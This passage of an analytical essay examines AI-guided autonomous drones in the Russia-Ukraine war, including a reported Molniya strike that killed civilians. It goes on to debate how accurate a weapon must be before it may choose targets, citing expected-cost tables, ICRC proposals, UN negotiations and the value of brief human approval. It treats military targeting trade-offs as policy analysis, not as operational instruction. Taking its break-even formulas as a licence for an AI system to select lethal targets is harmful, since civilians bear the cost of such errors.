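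Physical evidence supports a more recent Russian case. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, *New York Times*). Experts believe these are the first deaths that Russia has caused without a human in the loop, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). The drone flew with about half a dozen others, and none of them sent radio signals, so apparently nobody was watching through the Molniya's camera.

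*Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that operators directed the drone to a specific petrol station, where the software chose the object to hit. The drone never reached that object because it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The software's recognition may have worked perfectly, so the case isn't evidence that it misidentified anything. The case also shows how a combat record can mislead, because without a radio link the Russians might have learned only of an explosion near the petrol station and counted it as a success.

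Both sides seem to be moving toward greater autonomy. Russia reportedly began AI-guided test flights of the Molniya in May, two months before the deaths, after months of trials with the V2U. Tom's Hardware reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. The Ukrainian ministry's rules prohibit full autonomy and require a person to verify targets in the final stage, so these tests were presumably exceptions.

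It's harder to tell what ordinary units do. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming cut off their operators. A user quoted in Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), a Radio Svoboda report on how Ukrainian forces use AI, says that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away, even when the person can't see it, and puts a small square around it. This could equally describe a drone that attacks alone or one that suggests targets to its pilot. Zhluktenko said in August that all systems then on the battlefield largely kept a human in the loop, and an officer of another drone regiment told *New Scientist* that his unit always does.

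The Hornet shows why these weapons are hard to count. Rozouvan says it can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, while Zhluktenko says it locks on to a target that a person has picked. A drone can have both modes, and the 10,000 reported strikes may include strikes made in either.

Target lock can also turn into target selection without anyone planning it. Suppose a pilot marks a truck, the link fails, and the truck drives behind some trees. Five seconds later the drone's camera sees a truck on the other side. If the software accepts any truck, the drone may attack a different one, and it has in effect selected its own target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a longer version, in which an operator guides a drone to an area and the drone then searches for a target by itself. He warns that an error during a long flight could make the drone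 a threat to friendly forces or civilians. A crew should therefore ask what a drone does when it loses its target, as well as when it loses its link.

### How units and developers learn from each other

Ukrainian developers mostly train small recognition models on small sets of pictures, so they can retrain them quickly and run them on cheap chips. According to CSIS, the pictures come from several sources, including the companies' own battlefield operations and social media. The defence ministry can also select relevant footage from its larger collection and let approved companies train models on it in a protected system. ZIR's makers collect feedback from new pilots, fix the problems they report, and provide drone schools with lessons on the product. Pilots can learn the basics of ZIR's targeting in a day.

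This exchange can correct a fault within weeks, but it has some of the same gaps as combat records. Footage from successful attacks leaves out tanks that stayed hidden under nets, and drones lost to jamming often send no final pictures. A model retrained mainly on such footage may get better at recognising the kinds of targets it already recognised. Developers can reduce the problem by adding reconnaissance footage of areas where the drones found nothing and having people search it for missed targets.

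Some of the most useful information about a weapon may come from the enemy. Russian specialists who examined a damaged Bumblebee wrote two technical reports, in which they listed many limitations of the prototype but predicted that the technology would prove effective. Ukrainian investigators learned what the Molniya would attack by reading its unencrypted software. Ukrainian companies encrypt their own software to prevent this, but encryption also means that fewer outsiders can check the companies' claims.

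### How a reputation spreads

Crews also learn from other crews, and a bad reputation can outlast the fault that caused it. The American company Skydio sent its X2 reconnaissance drone to Ukraine with a radio that couldn't change frequency quickly. Russian jamming cut the link, and the drone's reputation among Ukrainian forces suffered. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to build the X10D, which can resist jamming. A unit that rejected the X10D because of stories about the X2 would be judging the new drone's target recognition by the old drone's radio fault. In Lee and See's terms, its distrust would lack specificity. Jajcay's criticism of piloted drones is also out of date if Trench Art is right that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem he described.

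War on the Rocks warns that operators bypass systems they don't trust, and that they learn not to trust software whose faults nobody has identified. There is less evidence from Ukraine that praise leads crews to overuse a weapon, although the Patriot crews' success against Scuds in 1991 led the US Army to overuse the Patriot.

Chance alone can produce both kinds of story. Suppose 20 units each fly the same drone ten times in a month, and its true success rate is 80%. There is about a 90% chance that at least one unit has ten successes out of ten, and about a 49% chance that at least one has five or more failures. A unit with ten successes may tell its neighbours that the drone never misses, while a unit with five failures may tell them that it's useless, and both would be reporting their own experience honestly.

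The same 200 flights are far more informative if somebody adds up the results. At a success rate of 80%, there would almost always be fewer than 55 failures in total. If new camouflage had cut the rate to 60%, there would almost always be more than 55, a clear signal to retest. A single unit at the lower rate would have only about a 37% chance of seeing five or more failures in its ten flights. But a rise in total failures shows only that the drones are hitting less often. If they had started to hit tractors instead of tanks and the crews counted every hit as a success, the total wouldn't change.

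## How accurate must a weapon be before it may choose?

A commander who knew exactly how often a drone attacks the wrong kind of object in a given district would still have to decide whether that was too often. Some people would accept a weapon that does as well as a soldier, or one that reaches a fixed accuracy. Others would accept a weapon only in places with few civilians, or would never let it attack people, however accurate it was.

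### As good as a soldier

People make mistakes too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. After 20 hours of fighting, intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place, wounding two Rangers.

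Supporters of autonomous weapons could cite this story, since a machine doesn't have to be perfect to do better than people did here. But Ramos argues against letting machines make the decision. He thinks software might have helped him by comparing the reports and flagging contradictions, but that it can't judge what people intend. A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

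A standard of "as good as a human" requires knowing how often humans make mistakes, and one incident can't establish that. Published figures are scarce, and the 84% often quoted for human analysts comes without a false-alarm rate. A proper comparison would need many trials, with soldiers as tired and frightened as they are in battle. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 2% of harmless vehicles, and testers want to show that a weapon's rate is less than one percentage point worse. If they accept a 5% risk of passing a weapon that is a full point worse, and want an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good, they need about 2,400 encounters with harmless vehicles for the soldiers and another 2,400 for the weapon.

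Soldiers and a weapon can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 vehicles are enemy tanks and the rest are civilian. Soldiers miss 40 tanks and attack 10 civilian vehicles, while the weapon misses 10 tanks and attacks 40 civilian vehicles. Both are right about 950 vehicles, but the weapon attacks four times as many civilian vehicles. A fair standard would therefore compare misses and false alarms separately.

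The comparison also assumes that a soldier would otherwise choose the target. If jamming prevents that, the commander's alternative may be to shell the whole area, wait, or do nothing. A weapon that is worse than a soldier with a clear view could still be much better than shelling and much worse than waiting.

### A fixed number

One senior officer in Lushenko's survey wanted precision above 95%. A senior American special operations officer, quoted by Semafor, urged troops to make sure AI causes violence only where they intend it. Taken literally, that would require 100% precision, which no weapon or soldier achieves.

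A numerical accuracy requirement is useful because a weapon can fail to meet it, but it must specify the environment. With its 5% false-alarm rate, the weapon in the earlier example would fall just short of 95% accuracy where half the vehicles are tanks, and only 49% of the targets it chose would be tanks where one vehicle in 20 is. A rule might allow no more than one wrong attack per 100 releases, in daylight, in areas with at most ten civilian vehicles. A crew could check most of those conditions before release.

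Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposes that before the Pentagon buys an AI system, suppliers be required to document where testers validated it, how it is known to fail, and which uses it isn't certified for. Crews could use this record to check when an accuracy figure applies, but not to work out why the figure should be 95% instead of 80% or 99%.

### Where a number could come from

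An expected-cost calculation gives one possible answer. Let q be the chance that an attack hits a real target, H the harm done by a wrong attack, and V the harm that follows if the weapon lets a real target go. On average, attacking does less harm than holding back if (1 − q)H is smaller than qV, which means

q > H / (H + V)

The table gives this break-even point for several ratios of H to V. The last two columns give the highest false-alarm rate at which a weapon that detects 90% of real targets would meet it.

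| Harm of a wrong attack, compared with letting a target go | Attacks that must be correct | Highest false-alarm rate if half the objects are targets | The same if one in 20 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% | Any | 47% |
| Equal | 50% | 90% | 4.7% |
| 4 times | 80% | 23% | 1.2% |
| 19 times | 95% | 4.7% | 0.25% |
| 99 times | 99% | 0.9% | 0.05% |

Suppose a ballistic missile would kill 20 people in a barracks, and a wrong shot would kill the two people in a friendly jet. A wrong shot would then kill one tenth as many people as the missile, so firing would be worthwhile even if only about 9% of alerts were real. If letting an ammunition truck go would lead to one death on average, and wrongly attacking a civilian truck would kill four people, attacking would be worthwhile only if at least 80% of the trucks attacked were carrying ammunition.

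The harm done by not firing depends on what else the crew can do. If they have an 80% chance of finding the ammunition truck again and destroying it safely, letting it go does only a fifth as much harm as it would if they had no second chance. A wrong attack is then 20 times as bad as holding back, and the break-even accuracy rises from 80% to 95%. Good reconnaissance therefore raises the accuracy a weapon needs, because a crew that can find the target again loses less by waiting.

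Using this calculation as a rule raises serious objections. The military that estimates the cost of not firing has a reason to exaggerate it, while the civilians who would suffer from a wrong attack have no say. The law also forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, whatever the military gains. The International Committee of the Red Cross promotes the law of war, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the definitions governing the legal status of people and objects call for judgements about values and context that "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula".

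Someone who would accept any weapon that is right at least 95% of the time, and none below that, is treating a wrong attack as 19 times as bad as letting a target escape. That ratio may be sensible for a particular road on a particular day, but it's unlikely to be right for both a missile attack on a warship and a search for trucks near a market.

### Only where there is little else to hit

Even Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace. According to the ICRC, this is close to what militaries mostly do now. They typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent or kept out, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. (It counts mines as a crude kind of autonomous weapon and says militaries have used those much less carefully.)

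The table shows why this standard is attractive. If nearly everything the weapon examines is a target, and a missed target could sink a ship, a mediocre recogniser may be good enough. But the number of non-targets in "open ocean" or "structured airspace" varies. The Harpoon that hit the *Jagvivek* was flying over a sea range that people believed was clear. Patriot crews in 2003 were watching a sky full of friendly aircraft. A useful rule would limit how many non-targets the weapon may meet and require someone to check that number.

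The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon released while the bus is carrying soldiers might strike it when it is carrying civilians again. The weapon would have recognised the bus correctly, so better recognition would not prevent this mistake.

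This restriction would rule out searches for pickups or for the propane tanks that some Russian drones apparently attack. It wouldn't stop a weapon from mistaking a tractor for a tank, or from attacking a friendly tank that it had correctly recognised as a tank. It could also put a military at a serious disadvantage against an enemy who moves ammunition in ordinary lorries, so commanders facing one will probably resist it.

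Limits on use can also loosen over time. The ICRC sees a trend towards using autonomous weapons in more places and against more kinds of target. Success in an easy setting encourages wider use, as it did with Patriot after the Gulf War.

### Never against people

The ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose stored target descriptions represent people. One of its officials told Al-Monitor (2026) that it isn't seeking to ban all autonomous weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban weapons that target people.

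Part of the case for a ban is about accuracy. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded gains legal protection at once, and a farmer with a rifle may have been protected all along. A weapon would have to recognise who is protected by using gestures and circumstances that no target description could fully list. The Red Cross finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using such weapons wouldn't pose a significant risk of breaking the law.

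That is a prediction, and better technology could weaken it. But even if tests showed that a drone recognised surrendering soldiers more reliably than frightened infantrymen do, the other arguments for a ban would remain. Police forces, criminals and armed groups might acquire the weapons. The Red Cross also holds that decisions about life and death should never be left to machines, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). That objection doesn't depend on how accurate the weapons are, so no test result could answer it.

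A critic could answer that tanks have people in them, so the ban would allow a drone to kill three crew members by attacking their tank but not to attack the same three on foot. The distinction makes more sense as a rule about identification than as one about killing, because a person's legal status may change before the weapon arrives, while a tank remains a military object. But if the crew have just raised a white flag from the hatch, an anti-tank weapon could attack people who are surrendering, just as an antipersonnel weapon could.

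A ban would harm soldiers who face an infantry assault while the enemy jams their drones. In the expected-cost formula, a ban treats the harm of a wrong attack as infinite, so the weapon would have to be right every time. A ban would also be hard to verify, because engineers can retrain a drone that recognises vehicles to recognise people without changing how it looks from outside.

### Accurate but unpredictable

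The Red Cross would also ban weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This is a different requirement from accuracy. Airmen could predict that a FIDO torpedo might chase a friendly ship, so they could keep it away from friendly ships. A neural network may be far more accurate, but its users may be unable to predict what mistakes it will make.

How strict this ban would be depends on what users have to predict. Gunners can't predict exactly where an artillery shell will land, but they know how widely shells scatter and can keep them away from a village. A network's measured error rate is a weaker guide than this scatter, though a weapon maker could argue that it is just as good. The network's errors depend on the scene, while shells scatter in much the same way whatever is on the ground. The ICRC considers probabilities inadequate for complex swarms and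 doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects. It is most opposed to software that continues to learn after release.

The standard could exclude most drones with learned recognisers, or might admit any weapon with enough test documentation, depending on how strictly "sufficiently" is read. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by asking testers to predict a weapon's error rate in several new settings before measuring it. If the predictions were repeatedly close, a commander would have some reason to believe the next one.

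### What governments and companies want

The Pentagon has set no public accuracy figure in its directive on autonomous weapons, which is due for revision. Its new targeting doctrine accepts that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. According to 72news.ru, a Russian site that summarises Bloomberg's report, the doctrine also acknowledges that relying solely on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical principles. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Bloomberg that human judgement remains at the centre of every targeting decision. His statement is compatible with the doctrine if he was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

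Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude AI models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Pentagon wanted to keep the models' full capabilities rather than accept the company's limits. It also cites reports that, during the war with Iran, Claude was part of Maven, software that helped people find targets. The disagreement over weapons was therefore about letting a model select targets rather than only recommend them.

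The two sides also disagreed about who should set the standard. A developer knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, and an order to use the model anyway doesn't make it more reliable. But a company has no democratic mandate to decide how a country fights, and soldiers could die if a supplier switched off software they depended on. President Trump sided with the military on the risk of a shutdown in a June memorandum, which bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying AI systems that the armed forces rely on unless the government approves. The rule could also delay the repair of a dangerous fault if officials are slow to approve changes. The Next Web doesn't report whether Anthropic would accept autonomous weapons if its models became more accurate.

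In June, British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets. One told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", Semafor reports. Other NATO countries were debating similar changes. If an enemy doesn't keep a human in the loop, its weapons may react faster, which can make it more dangerous to hold fire. That is a reason to lower the required accuracy only if the British weapon would actually counter that enemy, since the enemy's choice doesn't make the weapon any better at recognising a tank.

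Governments at the UN agreed more on wording than on what it requires. A group of experts adopted a set of possible rules by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The July draft, as the ICRC describes it, prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit. It also called for human judgement and control, tests in realistic and varied conditions, and target selection that is "adequately predictable and reliable". The draft didn't ban attacks on people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature.

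Even the agreed terms mean different things to different governments. In a statement recorded by the United Nations, Turkey said that "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standard and don't require constant human control of a weapon. It also opposed using the text as a step towards a binding treaty. By then more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on that basis, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

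Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the November review conference to open talks on a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* says that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. The compromise gives the experts two more years. They may recommend that the result become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), but governments don't have to accept the recommendation.

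Le Poidevin reports that the chair of the expert group warned in March that supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. It could be much stricter, for example by banning attacks on people outright. But it would bind only the countries that joined, and the main producers would probably stay out.

### Do a few seconds of approval help?

Many governments say that a human must approve or supervise each attack. How much human approval can make up for a weapon's inaccuracy depends on how well the approver can tell right attacks from wrong ones. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

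Suppose a wrong attack is four times as bad as letting a target go, and a weapon proposes 100 attacks, of which 80 are right. A hurried human approver stops 20% of the wrong attacks and 5% of the right ones, which is four of each. Approval is worthwhile here because it prevents four times as much harm as it causes. If 95 of the 100 attacks were right, the same approver would stop only one wrong attack but nearly five right ones, and would do slightly more harm than good. As weapons become more accurate, approvers must get better at telling wrong attacks from right ones for their approval to remain worthwhile.

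Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if the mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defences that must act without delay would be exempt. The group says that people need at least about three seconds to form even a basic understanding of a situation, and that their understanding improves noticeably until about seven. A legal minimum would also make autonomy the exception that someone must justify.

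Some of this evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, who had to understand the traffic around them. An operator may have to decide whether a blurred shape is a missile launcher, which could take much longer. The group also argues that automatic and manual modes do not differ meaningfully in engagements of 10 seconds or less, like the Patriot shootdowns, which implies that its own figure of five seconds is too short. The group replies that the figure is a bare minimum and that operators also need training and clear displays.

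The claim about 10 seconds may be too pessimistic for simple decisions. In the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets had 7 or 10 seconds and seldom followed wrong advice on the easier pictures. But they could see the shape of the aircraft. An operator who sees only an icon and the word "hostile" could look at it for a minute and still have no way to spot a mistake.

The exemptions would remove much of the rule's effect. Fast defensive systems, where operators have the least time, wouldn't have to comply. A munition that has lost its radio link couldn't comply, so commanders would need a waiver for the missions in which they most want autonomy. In most other attacks, people could already take more than five seconds. The rule might even do harm there if commanders began to treat five seconds as enough, since one officer could then approve 1,000 attacks in 83 minutes.

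The delay would usually do little to hinder an attack, because a truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels about 42 metres in five seconds and a drone's tracker can normally follow it. Congress could therefore set a longer minimum for attacks on vehicles, or let tests determine it. Testers could show crews a mixture of right and wrong targets, vary the time allowed, and count how many of each the crews reject. If crews stop no more wrong attacks in five seconds than they would by rejecting targets at random, their approval does not improve accuracy, and the military would have to judge the weapon as if it were choosing alone.
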